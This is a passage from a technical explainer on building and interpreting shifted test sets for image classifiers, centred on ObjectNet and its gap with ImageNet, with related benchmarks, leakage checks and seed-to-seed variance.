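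The final ObjectNet set has 50,000 images, about 160 per class. Only 113 of its classes are also in ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that these contain 18,574 images. Scores for ImageNet classifiers normally cover only these images. In the original tests, the scores were 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

### What random assignment does

Suppose 90% of plunger photographs on the web show a bathroom, but only 10% of toaster photographs do. A classifier choosing between the two can answer "plunger" whenever the photograph shows a bathroom and be right nine times out of ten, without using the object. If both objects appear equally often in all four rooms, the room doesn't help the classifier tell them apart.

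Random assignment also makes comparisons between rooms fairer. Barbu and colleagues could randomly assign objects to rooms, whereas nobody can randomly assign diseases to hospital scanners. If every class appears equally often in each room, lower accuracy in bathrooms can't be due to bathrooms containing harder kinds of object.

The results can be divided only so finely. Four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, so a class with 160 images lacks most of them. Dividing a class by room alone leaves about 40 images per room, but dividing it by rotation alone leaves only about three per rotation.

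Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting images can skew the distribution, which can partly undo the randomization. If workers told to take a toaster to the bathroom often stay in the kitchen, and reviewers delete those pictures, the final set will have too few toasters in bathrooms. Barbu and colleagues also warn that the dataset records the rotation the software requested, and that the actual rotations are less evenly spread.

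### What the design leaves uncontrolled

ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that a person can safely move, so it can't be used to test how a classifier handles vehicles or wild animals. Pose still depends partly on the class, because some objects are hard to balance on one corner. Workers held some objects and propped up others, so a hand in the picture can be a clue to the class. Some classes also have typical colours, which random assignment can't change.

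The instructions specified a room but not where in it to put the object or how much clutter to allow. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises them for giving classifiers cluttered scenes containing several objects when the label referred to only one. Part of the difficulty may therefore be working out which object the label refers to.

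ObjectNet did not control which phones its workers used. Barbu and colleagues note that low-end cameras easily produce unrecognizable pictures in dim rooms, but for each image they list only the room, viewpoint and rotation, not the phone model. ObjectNet can therefore expose problems with background and pose, but it can't show whether a classifier does worse on photos from one phone than from another. Differences between the workers' phones and the cameras behind ImageNet may also account for part of the overall drop in accuracy.

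### The training ban and the red border

Barbu and colleagues released ObjectNet without a training set because images collected together can share regularities that people don't notice but large models can exploit. The licence on Hugging Face's *ObjectNet* page, which hosts a copy of the images, permits commercial use but forbids using the images to tune the parameters of any model.

The licence also requires anyone who posts an ObjectNet image on the web to include its one-pixel red border. Testers remove the border before running a model. If images from the set end up in training data, the border shows where they came from. Such leaks happen. A popular set of bird photographs, for example, overlaps with ImageNet.

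The border can't prevent training on the images, disappears if somebody crops them, and is of little use when a company keeps its training data private. The ban still lets a developer train 50 models elsewhere and keep the one that scores best on ObjectNet, which fits the choice of model to the images without tuning any parameter on them. Barbu and colleagues suggest collecting a new version regularly, which would help with both problems.

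### Other ways to make a shifted test set

ObjectNet is one of several designs, and a low score means something different on each.

| Test set | Source of the images | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | New photographs with random backgrounds and poses | Does the model depend on the usual background or pose? |
| ImageNetV2 | A repeat of ImageNet's own collection | Does the score hold on new pictures from the same recipe? |
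| ImageNet-A | Web pictures that one network got wrong | Do other models share that network's weaknesses? |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet pictures with distortions added by software | How fast does accuracy fall as a known distortion grows? |
| WILDS | Several collections, some with unseen hospitals or camera traps | Does the model work somewhere that supplied no training data? |
| ImageNet-ES | ImageNet pictures photographed again from a screen | How do light and camera settings affect accuracy? |

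### Repeating the original collection

ImageNetV2 is the replication by Recht and colleagues on which classifiers lost 11 to 14 points. To reason about the loss, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new error rates into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}) .$$

Here $S$ is the old test set, $D$ is the wider population it came from, and $S'$ and $D'$ are their new counterparts. The first part is the adaptivity gap, the effect of developers tuning their models on the old test images for years. The second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is chance, which is too small to explain the drop. Newer classifiers could have benefited most from tuning on the old test set, yet they lost no more accuracy than older ones. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, which leaves the difference between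 the populations as the remaining explanation.

That difference can come from a small decision. At least ten workers judged whether each candidate picture showed the right object, and the researchers called the share who said yes the picture's selection frequency. They then drew three test sets from the same pool of pictures.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original |
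|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Sample from pictures with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers had removed wrongly labelled pictures from all three sets, so the rule alone moved average accuracy by 14 points.

The matching rule is itself biased, which Engstrom and colleagues traced to the impossibility of measuring a selection frequency exactly. Suppose each worker accepts a clear picture with a probability of 80% and an unclear one with a probability of 50%. In a pool where nine pictures in ten are unclear, 42% of those with at least eight votes out of ten are unclear pictures that scored high by chance. If only half the pool is unclear, the share falls to 7%. Two sets can therefore match in measured frequency even though one is harder.

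### Keeping the pictures that a model gets wrong

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from pictures that ResNet-50, a widely used network, misclassified. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist, a site where people post wildlife sightings. They ran two versions of the network on ten crops of each picture and deleted the picture if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925 pictures. They then limited how often the same mistake could recur, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of these by hand. Across all 200 classes, ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures.

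The 80 dragonflies are about one in a thousand of the original pictures, and ResNet-50 fails on them by design. Its score on them doesn't tell us how often it fails on dragonflies. For some other model B, the score comes only from pictures that the filtering model A got wrong, whereas B's accuracy on the whole pool is

$$P(B\text{ right}) = P(A\text{ right})\,P(B\text{ right}\mid A\text{ right}) + P(A\text{ wrong})\,P(B\text{ right}\mid A\text{ wrong}) .$$

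A test set made only of pictures that model A gets wrong can't be used to measure how well model B does on the pictures A gets right. Suppose A fails on 11% of a pool of pictures, and B is right on 5% of those and 98% of the rest. B would score 5% on the filtered set but about 88% on the whole pool.

Keeping only the pictures that one model gets wrong can also distort comparisons. If two models are each right on 90% of pictures and their errors are unrelated, the first model scores zero on its own failures and the second scores 90%. Using the second model's failures instead would reverse the ranking. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) had a milder version of this problem, because a network called EfficientNet had got half of its images wrong. The researchers therefore also compared people and networks on the other half. EfficientNet got all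 of those images right, which creates the opposite bias, so it helps to report results for both halves.

ImageNet-A is still good evidence that classifiers share weaknesses. DenseNet-121 was not used to filter the pictures but scored only about 2% on them, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal pictures of the same 200 classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%, so people can recognize most of the pictures.

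Borji (2023), in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)*, agrees that test sets made of images that models get wrong measure worst-case accuracy. D2O instead mixes easy and hard images, which may not be used for training and carry a green border. Borji claims that it predicts average-case performance, but the collectors deliberately favoured odd items and added AI-generated pictures. Estimating a typical error rate requires a sample from a defined population, such as the photographs users will send, and D2O's hand-picked images were not drawn from one.

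### Distorting existing pictures

ImageNet-C is built from ImageNet's validation images and requires no new photographs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) describes applying 15 kinds of distortion to these images, each at five strengths. The distortions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects. With 75 versions of each of the 50,000 original images, the test set has 3.75 million pictures.

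Every distorted picture has a clean original with the same object, background and pose, so the distortion is the only possible cause of a new error. But a developer who trains on the same distortions will get a misleadingly high score. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), a later version of the paper, therefore provides four extra distortions for use during development, one from each family. One is spatter, which imitates mud or rain on the lens.

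### Leaving out hospitals and camera traps

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) adapts ten existing data sets to test models on distribution shifts that occur in practice. Some take their test data from places absent from the training data, which is similar to testing on a held-out device. Others resemble a stratified evaluation and often use the result for the worst group as their main score.

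One of the ten datasets contains 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. The model has to identify animals in photographs from traps that supplied no training images. Each trap is in a different place, with its own background, vegetation, camera angle and mix of species, so the test changes the location as well as the camera.

Another dataset consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, in which the model has to detect breast cancer that has spread there. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The shifted test set has 85,054 patches from only ten slides at one other hospital, so treating the patches as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow. The 33,560 in-distribution test patches come from the same 30 slides as the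 training patches, so the model can benefit from having seen the same tissue. This probably makes the accuracy gap between the hospitals look larger than it would if both test sets came from new patients.

Koh and colleagues also selected by outcome when they built WILDS, but they selected whole data sets. They included only data sets with a substantial drop in performance, which ruled out candidates such as a driving data set split by location. WILDS is useful for testing remedies, but it can't show how often a change of place harms a model.

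### Photographing pictures under controlled settings

ImageNet-C alters pictures after they are taken. Baek and colleagues instead varied the camera settings and lighting when taking them. They displayed 2,000 pictures from a 200-class subset of ImageNet on a large screen in a dark room and photographed them with the ceiling lights on and off. For the 1,000 test pictures, they used all 27 combinations of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, plus five shots with automatic exposure. Taking these 32 shots of each picture under both lighting conditions gave 64,000 test images. A separate validation set used 64 manual combinations and has 138,000 images, bringing the total to 202,000.

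The ImageNet-ES images test something that ImageNet-C doesn't. When Baek and colleagues added heavier digital distortions to a network's training, its accuracy rose by almost six points on ImageNet-C but fell by about one point on ImageNet-ES.

From the darkest combination of manual settings to the brightest, ISO rises 64-fold, exposure time 250-fold and aperture area about tenfold, which together increase exposure by a factor of roughly 160,000. A sensible photographer would avoid many of these combinations, and some pictures lose the features needed to recognize the object. Average accuracy over all 27 combinations therefore does not show how well a model would perform in normal use.

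ResNet-50 scored 32% with automatic exposure, compared with 50% on average across the manual settings and 86% on the original pictures. The largest model in the comparison did better with automatic exposure than its average across the manual settings. A bright screen in a dark room is hard for a light meter to judge, so the set-up may partly explain ResNet-50's low score.

Baek and colleagues recognize that a flat, glowing screen doesn't interact with light as a real object does. Their follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025), introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 images of 1,000 pictures under six lighting conditions. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it uses printed pictures instead of a screen. Prints reflect light but are still flat, and Yuan and colleagues' experiments with printed photographs showed how much print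 size and zoom can affect the score. Both sets vary the settings and the light, so neither replaces a comparison between camera models.

### Building a set for one application

Suppose a chain of hardware shops has an app that identifies spare parts from customers' photographs, and the chain wants to know whether the app fails on unusual backgrounds or particular phones. It would first write down who will use the app, which parts they will photograph and which differences between photographs matter. Each part in the test must also match a label the app can give. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes had such a match, which its makers accepted because they wanted a general test set. If the shops did the same, they would pay for pictures they couldn't score.

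The next choice is whether to photograph objects in homes or in a laboratory. Leung and colleagues used a laboratory, where a drone flew around each object, stopped at eight angles and took 30 pictures at each. This gives precise angles and several views of the same object, but their 120,000 images show only 500 objects. Adding more pictures of one wrench doesn't show how the app handles other wrenches. Pictures taken in customers' homes have more variety, but their poses are less exact and more of them are unusable.

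By lending out phones, the organizers can then randomly assign each participant a phone, which ObjectNet did not do, along with a part, a background and an angle. Better still, each participant can photograph the same part with two phones, in random order and without moving the part, which allows the paired comparison used for scanners. Participants should also take one picture of the part as they normally would. Without these pictures, the organizers couldn't tell whether a low score came from the odd poses or from these homes, phones and parts being harder.

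The number of pictures needed depends on the smallest difference in accuracy the test should detect. By the earlier calculation, detecting a difference between 90% accuracy on one phone and 80% on another takes 196 independent pictures per phone, or 784 for four phones. If reviewers reject the same share as they did for ObjectNet, participants have to take about 1,500. ObjectNet's workers needed about 1.5 minutes per object and earned $10 an hour, which comes to about 48 cents in wages per usable picture if workers are also paid for rejected ones.

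A small pilot will show whether people understand the instructions. Reviewers who can't see the app's answers then apply rejection rules written in advance and record the reason for each rejection. The results should include the rejection rate for each phone, like the share of ungradable images for each retinal camera. Asking a few people to identify the parts from the final pictures shows how many are recognizable.

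Before anyone runs the app on the pictures, the organizers should set some participants aside for development and keep the rest for the final test. Developers can study failures on the first group's pictures and try fixes there. The organizers should keep the final test pictures private and log each time someone tests a model on them.

The average over random conditions differs from the accuracy customers will get. If the app is right on 90% of parts in a normal position and 60% of those in an odd one, a test set split evenly between the two gives 75%. If 95% of customers' pictures show a normal position, the expected accuracy is 88.5%. The shops can make this correction because they kept pictures from both conditions, including those the app got right, and recorded the condition of each.

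## Reading the gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet

A network trained on ImageNet scores far lower on ObjectNet, but the size of the drop depends on which classes, part of the picture and list of possible answers the tester chooses. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues tested six such networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that the two sets share. Accuracy dropped by 40 to 45 points, and the drop was about the same whether a network had one guess per picture or five. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap showed no sign of closing.

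### Comparing the same classes

A network trained on ImageNet can only output one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it misclassifies every picture from the 200 ObjectNet classes that ImageNet lacks. ResNet-152, the network that Barbu and colleagues studied most closely, correctly classified 29% of the pictures from the classes the two datasets share. Counting all 50,000 ObjectNet pictures would have lowered its score to about 11%, but only because most of them belong to classes outside ImageNet.

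The ImageNet score should also cover only the 113 classes that the two datasets share, which is how Barbu and colleagues compared them. These classes were slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so using all 1,000 would have made the gap look a little larger. ImageNet has 5,650 validation pictures for the shared classes, enough to estimate accuracy to within about one point.

The list of permitted answers also affects the score. If a tester lets the network choose only among the 113 shared classes, its score can rise but never fall, because this removes only wrong answers. A fair comparison therefore uses the same list for both sets.

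### Retraining on ObjectNet pictures

Barbu and colleagues ban training on ObjectNet, but they made one exception to test whether a network only needed a few examples of its pictures. They retrained only ResNet-152's last layer, which turns the network's internal description of a picture into a class.

| ObjectNet images per class used for retraining | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
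|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | not possible |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points. The gain was only ten points on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. The ObjectNet paper infers that the difficulty comes from the varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, rather than from a peculiarity of the photographs that a network could learn from a few examples.

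The experiment supports only part of this. The gain from 29% to 50% is about half of the original loss, so examples did help. Retraining the last layer also tests only whether the network's existing description of a picture is good enough, and a network retrained throughout might have learned more. Training also can't correct a wrong label in the test set or reveal which of several objects a label refers to, so these problems would have limited the gains even if pose and background had no effect. The comparison with the other datasets is also inexact, because the network was probably learning new classes on those datasets and had more to gain from its first examples.

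### How much background and pose explain

Barbu and colleagues then divided ResNet-152's results by background, rotation and viewpoint. For background, they ranked the four rooms by accuracy within each class, then averaged the scores at each rank across classes. The top and bottom averages differed by about 15 points. The same procedure gave a difference of about 20 points for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They reasoned that the averages would be fairly even if these features didn't matter, and concluded that the three together account for much of the drop in accuracy.

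Ranking conditions by accuracy produces a gap between the best and worst even when the conditions have no effect, because scores vary by chance. For the same reason, the lowest-scoring of several cameras tends to look worse than it is. Averaging over 113 classes doesn't cancel the gap, because every class contributes one in the same direction.

Barbu and colleagues did not publish a chance level, but we can estimate one. The shared classes have 164.4 pictures each on average, or about 41 per room. If the room has no effect and the network is right 29% of the time, the standard error of its accuracy in one room is

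$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41.1}} \approx 0.071,$$

or 7.1 points. The highest of four independent, bell-shaped results with the same true value exceeds the lowest by 2.06 standard errors on average, which gives a gap of 14.6 points. Each of the three viewpoints has about 55 pictures per class and a standard error of 6.1 points. For three results the multiplier is 1.69, so the expected gap is 10.4 points.

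This calculation assumes that pictures are independent and spread evenly over classes and conditions, and that every class has an accuracy of 29%. The last assumption is wrong, since accuracy was 60 to 80% for plungers, safety pins and drills, and under 5% for French presses, pitchers and plates. Scores vary less by chance when accuracy is close to 0 or 100%, so if the class accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, the expected gaps fall to about 13 points for background and 9 for viewpoint.

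Chance alone could therefore produce nearly all of the 15-point gap for background. Real differences and noise add up as variances, though, so the real effect of the room is larger than the remaining point or two. Under the same assumptions, the true difference between a class's best and worst room would be between $\sqrt{15^2 - 14.6^2} \approx 3$ and $\sqrt{15^2 - 13^2} \approx 7$ points. For viewpoint, the result is 11 to 12 points. The published gaps are rounded, so the estimate for background could easily be zero or ten. These calculations weaken the evidence for effects as large as claimed, especially for background, but they don't show that the effects are absent, and the viewpoint gap is well above what chance would give.

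The 20-point gap for rotation is harder to check. With 50 rotations and about three pictures per rotation in each class, the best and worst rotations would differ by well over 50 points by chance alone. Barbu and colleagues must have grouped the rotations or measured the gap in some other way, but they don't explain how.

They also report that accuracy returns to nearly its ImageNet level when they keep only the conditions in which the network did best. This is weak evidence that the conditions affect accuracy, because selecting them by their scores would raise accuracy even if they had no effect.

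A better test would split each class's pictures at random into two halves, rank the rooms on one half and measure the gap between them on the other. If rooms don't matter, that gap will be close to zero. A tester could also pool the classes and compare all kitchens with all bathrooms. Each room then has about 4,600 pictures, and chance produces a gap of only about 1.4 points. But pooling misses effects that differ between classes. A kitchen may help a network recognize toasters and hinder it with plungers, and the two effects would cancel out.

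Other work suggests that orientation still matters for newer systems. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about distorted pictures. On the more visual of two question sets, flipping the picture vertically did more harm than 39 of 42 kinds of distortion at their highest strength. A flip can also make text unreadable or change the right answer to a question about position, so this result may overstate the models' difficulty with objects in odd poses.

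### Cropping to the object

In his 2020 reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji measured how much of the drop in accuracy came from the rest of the scene. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the classes shared with ImageNet and gave six networks only the boxed area. Accuracy on bananas, for example, was 70% with boxes and 27% on whole pictures.

Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in Borji's own runs. But his cropped scores were only 10 to 15 points higher than the scores Barbu and colleagues had published, because his scores on whole pictures were lower than theirs. He suspects that they combined a network's predictions over several altered copies of each picture, which he did not do. Subtracting 10 to 15 points from the published loss of 40 to 45 leaves about 25 to 35. Borji estimated that at least 15 points would remain if the full 30-point gain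 applied to the published scores. Subtracting 30 from 40 to 45 gives 10 to 15, but a large gap remains either way.

Borji treats the cluttered scenes as a flaw in the original test, because ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up. A network that answers "table" for a picture labelled "mug" gets no credit, though the picture may also contain a table. This probably happened often, but it is unlikely to explain most of the drop in accuracy, because allowing five guesses should have made it much less of a problem, and accuracy also fell by 40 to 45 points with five guesses.

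Besides settling which object the label means, a box gives the network the object's location, marked by someone who already knew the label. Cropping to the box also removes most of the background, which ObjectNet was designed to vary, and enlarges the object, since networks usually resize every picture to a fixed number of pixels.

That last effect may be considerable. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a large image encoder from Meta, a model that converts a picture into a list of numbers that other programs can use. The paper describes a short extra stage of training on high-resolution pictures. After this stage, accuracy on ImageNet was fairly stable across picture sizes, while accuracy on ObjectNet improved at higher resolutions. Small objects would explain this pattern, though there may be other reasons.

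Cropping also helps on other photographs. In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, a longer version of his study, Borji (2021) trained three copies of a network on ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Each copy was tested on the same kind of picture it was trained on. Accuracy was 66.9% with whole pictures, 78.0% with objects cropped to their boxes, and 80.3% with objects cut out along their outlines. With 300 test pictures, each figure has a margin of error of about five points. Even so, the 11-point gain from boxes suggests that cropping to a box makes recognition easier in general when training and test pictures are cropped the same way.

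To estimate the gap between cropped objects fairly, we would therefore need to crop the ImageNet pictures too. If cropping raised accuracy by 25 points on ObjectNet and 5 on ImageNet, for instance, it would narrow the gap by 20 points. Without the ImageNet figure, we can't tell how much of Borji's gain is specific to ObjectNet.

Which score is more useful depends on the application. An app whose user taps on the object works with something close to Borji's boxes. A household robot has to find the object first, and its boxes will sometimes be wrong, so its accuracy will probably be lower than the accuracy Borji reports. Borji also suggests accepting the name of any object in the scene as correct. This would remove the ambiguity without removing the background, but somebody would first have to label every object in every picture.

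### Wrong labels and the human score

While drawing the boxes, Borji found pictures labelled "pillow", "skirt" and "tray" that showed something else. Other objects, such as a tennis racket and a shovel, were almost impossible to recognize, and some pet food containers were identifiable only by the writing on them. Some pairs of classes, such as "padlock" and "combination lock", overlap in meaning. He says that "a large number" of the pictures are hard for people, but he did not count them.

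Barbu and colleagues put human accuracy at around 95%, based on seven annotators, and called the result preliminary. They attribute the consistent human errors to unusual objects and to viewpoints that hide an object's shape. Their account and Borji's can both be right, because a 5% human error rate would mean about 930 errors on the 18,574 pictures in the shared classes, more than enough to include Borji's examples.

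The 95% isn't directly comparable with a network's score, because people had an easier task. Barbu and colleagues asked them which objects were in the scene. Someone who lists a table, a mug and a spoon has included the mug, whereas a network with one guess can name only one object. A proper comparison would have people pick one name from the network's list, using the same pictures with the same cropping. The networks in the 2019 test scored so far below 95% that the difference in tasks hardly affected the conclusion, but it could affect whether people are still ahead of a system that scores 88%.

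### Scores published in 2025

Recent encoders do much better. Many learn from pictures and captions from the web, and testers usually score them in one of two ways. In a zero-shot test, the system picks the name that best fits a picture from a list of class names, without any training on the classes. In a linear probe, the tester freezes the encoder and trains a single layer on ImageNet's labelled pictures to turn the encoder's output into classes.

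The zero-shot scores below come from *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studies another family of Meta encoders, and the linear-probe scores come from *DINOv3*. All scores are percentages.

| Encoder | ImageNet, zero-shot | ObjectNet, zero-shot, 113 classes | ObjectNet, zero-shot, 313 classes | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
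| PEcore G | 85.4 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 89.3 | 80.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 89.1 | 78.6 |
| InternVL-C | 83.2 | 80.6 | 67.2 | – | – |
| DINOv3 | – | – | – | 88.4 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2 | – | – | – | 87.3 | 66.4 |

The linear probe is the closest to the 2019 test because its last layer is also trained on ImageNet. The three best encoders score 9 to 11 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so roughly a quarter of the original gap remains. This comparison is approximate because these ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes. ResNet-152 misclassified 71% of the ObjectNet pictures from shared classes, and PEcore G misclassified about 20%.

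In the zero-shot test on 113 classes, the gap has disappeared, and the two best encoders score three points higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The system presumably chooses among only 113 names for ObjectNet, compared with 1,000 for ImageNet, so the higher scores don't show that ObjectNet's pictures are easier. A like-for-like comparison would require an ImageNet score on the same 113 classes with the same list of names.

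Bolya and colleagues point out that the 113-class version rewards systems for being good at ImageNet's classes. They therefore also tested all 313, which zero-shot systems can do because the tester only has to supply more names. Every score fell by 9 to 13 points. The fall comes partly from the longer list of names, so it doesn't show that the other 200 classes are harder to recognize. The larger set separated the systems better. PEcore G led InternVL-C by 7.6 points on 113 classes and 11.8 on 313. PEcore G's lead of 0.2 points over SigLIP 2 on 113 classes is too small to mean anything with 18,574 pictures.

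The same encoder, PEcore G, therefore scores 79%, 80% or 88% on ObjectNet depending on the protocol. That spread is as wide as the gap that remains under the linear probe. Zero-shot scores also depend on wording. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) reports that the choice of class names and surrounding text strongly affects accuracy on ImageNet. Comparing two ObjectNet scores requires knowing the classes, class names, prompts, image size and any cropping used for each. Scores obtained with Borji's boxes should be listed in a separate column.

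Errors in ImageNet's labels also distort the gap. The same study found that recent encoders scored 83 to 85% with the original validation labels and 91 to 93% on a cleaned version of the set. Part of this increase may come from removing ambiguous pictures, which would make the set easier. But if wrong labels lower the ImageNet score more than the ObjectNet score, the true gap is larger than the published one.

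Most published ObjectNet scores are for encoders, and few exist for the conversational vision-language models that many people now use. Testing those models would require care, because label errors can change the scores by several percentage points. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), correcting ImageNet's labels raised measured accuracy from 76.4% to 82.4% for GPT-4o and from 68.7% to 76.7% for the largest Qwen3-VL model. That GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Many conversational models contain an encoder like those in the table, but a good encoder score doesn't guarantee that the whole system will answer correctly in words.

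### Familiar pictures or leaked ones

The encoders in the table were trained on far more varied pictures than ImageNet's. PEcore G was trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs from the web. These probably include many phone snapshots of household objects on beds and bathroom floors, for instance in listings of second-hand goods. If so, ObjectNet is more familiar to the encoder than it was to ResNet-152. The encoder can still recognize an upturned chair, which is useful, but its score no longer shows whether a system can recognize chairs in positions it has rarely seen.

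The training method also contributed to the higher scores, along with the data. Bolya and colleagues changed their encoder's training method step by step while keeping the same 2.3 billion training pictures. Adding heavy random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirror images raised ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4 points. They tracked each change by its effect on ImageNet and on an average of six test sets, including ObjectNet. The licence allows this, but it means that ObjectNet helped guide the design of the system it was later used to test.

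A separate problem is that test pictures can end up in a model's training data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a search of CLIP's training data for copies of test pictures from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the highest was 21.5%. ObjectNet had no overlap, because its pictures were taken after CLIP's training data was collected. Encoders trained on later web pictures could have been trained on ObjectNet pictures, since ObjectNet has been online since 2019.

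Low overlap rates also don't settle whether leakage affected the results. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticizes the CLIP analysis for assuming that the copied pictures are as hard as the rest of the test set. It also argues that training pictures that resemble test pictures, without being copies, help explain good results on shifted test sets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) notes that developers have mostly checked their own models, often concluding that leakage made little difference, and calls for independent checks.

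A rough calculation shows how much leakage could matter. If a share $f$ of the test pictures has leaked, and the model gets all of these right instead of scoring its usual accuracy $a$ on them, its overall score rises by $f(1-a)$. For example, if 5% of the pictures leaked and accuracy would have been 75%, the gain is about 1.3 points. Leakage could explain the full rise from DINOv2's 66.4% to DINOv3's 79.0% only if more than a third of the pictures had leaked.

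A web crawl could in principle pick up all of ObjectNet, but to memorize the answers a model would also need the class names, and pictures in a dataset archive often have no useful captions. DINOv3 learned from pictures without any text, and its classification layer was trained only on ImageNet. Seeing ObjectNet pictures might have improved its features for them, but it couldn't have learned their labels. So its 79% on ObjectNet is good evidence that recent encoders have made real progress on such pictures.

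Developers with access to the training data can search it for ObjectNet's pictures, including cropped copies without the red border. Outsiders can collect new pictures with the same instructions and test both the new encoder and an old network that can't have seen either set. The old network's scores show whether the new pictures are harder. Suppose it scores 29% on the original pictures and 27% on the new ones, while the encoder falls from 80% to 70%. The encoder's drop is eight points larger, which would point to leakage or to years of tuning on the original set. Before drawing that conclusion, the tester should repeat the comparison with several old networks, since harder pictures don't necessarily lower every model's accuracy by the same amount.

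## Repeating the test on retrained copies of the model

Training the same network twice on the same pictures gives two different models, because training starts from random numbers and takes the pictures in a random order. Both depend on the random seed, a number that the developer sets or the software picks. Copies that differ only in their seed usually score almost the same on the standard test, so developers tend to treat them as interchangeable. Their scores can differ much more on a new camera or on ObjectNet.

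D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. Suppose one copy of a retinopathy classifier relies on the shape of haemorrhages and another relies partly on their colour. Both work on the cameras that supplied the training images, so they score equally well on the standard test, but only the first still works on a camera that renders red differently.

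To look for underspecification, the tester trains several copies of the model, changing only the seed, and runs them all on the standard test and on each stratified or shifted test. The tester then compares the standard deviation of the copies' scores across these tests. A small standard deviation doesn't show that the model is safe, because if the training data contain a strong spurious correlation, every copy may learn it and fail in the same way.

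The figures below come from the 2020 preprint. In the 2022 journal version, D'Amour and colleagues kept the conclusion but broadened the definition of the procedure to include how the developer validates a model as well as how they train it. A developer can therefore make a procedure less underspecified by adding tests, without changing the training.

### Fifty copies of one network

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million pictures, but repeated only the last stage of its training, so the results leave out any variation that repeating the pretraining would add.

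On ObjectNet, accuracy averaged 25.9% for ResNet-50 and 52.0% for BiT. The spread among copies was about 0.2 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT, or two and five times the spread on ImageNet. Both are small compared with the 40 to 45 points that networks of this kind lose between the two test sets, so testing any one copy would have led to the same conclusion about ObjectNet.

The copies agreed much less on individual pictures. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the shared classes, and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements must be cases where both copies gave wrong answers, since each was right on only about a quarter of those pictures. Still, a user whose app switched from one copy to the other would see about half the answers on such pictures change, with almost no change in average accuracy.

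The spread was larger on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially distorted pictures. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) summarize it as orders of magnitude larger than on clean pictures for some distortions. The rank correlations between tests were weak, so the copy that did best on pixelation was not reliably among the best on motion blur or low contrast. Choosing a copy for its performance on one distortion is therefore a poor way to get good performance on the others.

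### How much of the spread is noise

Retrained copies of a model can get different scores even if none is better than the others. Each copy gets a slightly different set of borderline pictures right, and on a limited test set these differences don't fully cancel out. This sampling error makes the spread of scores look larger on small test sets.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to subtract it. If a share $\varepsilon_i$ of the copies gets picture $i$ wrong, and the test set has $n$ pictures, the estimated variance of the copies' true accuracy is

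$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_{\text{observed}} - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right).$$

The last term is the variance that the copies' scores would have if their errors on different pictures were independent.

Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The spread in the copies' accuracy on the 10,000 test pictures was 0.15 points, but the estimated spread in their true accuracy was only 0.03. When he split the test set in half, the quarter of copies that did best on one half beat the average by 0.02 points on the other. Retraining until a copy scores high on the standard test therefore adds almost nothing to its true accuracy.

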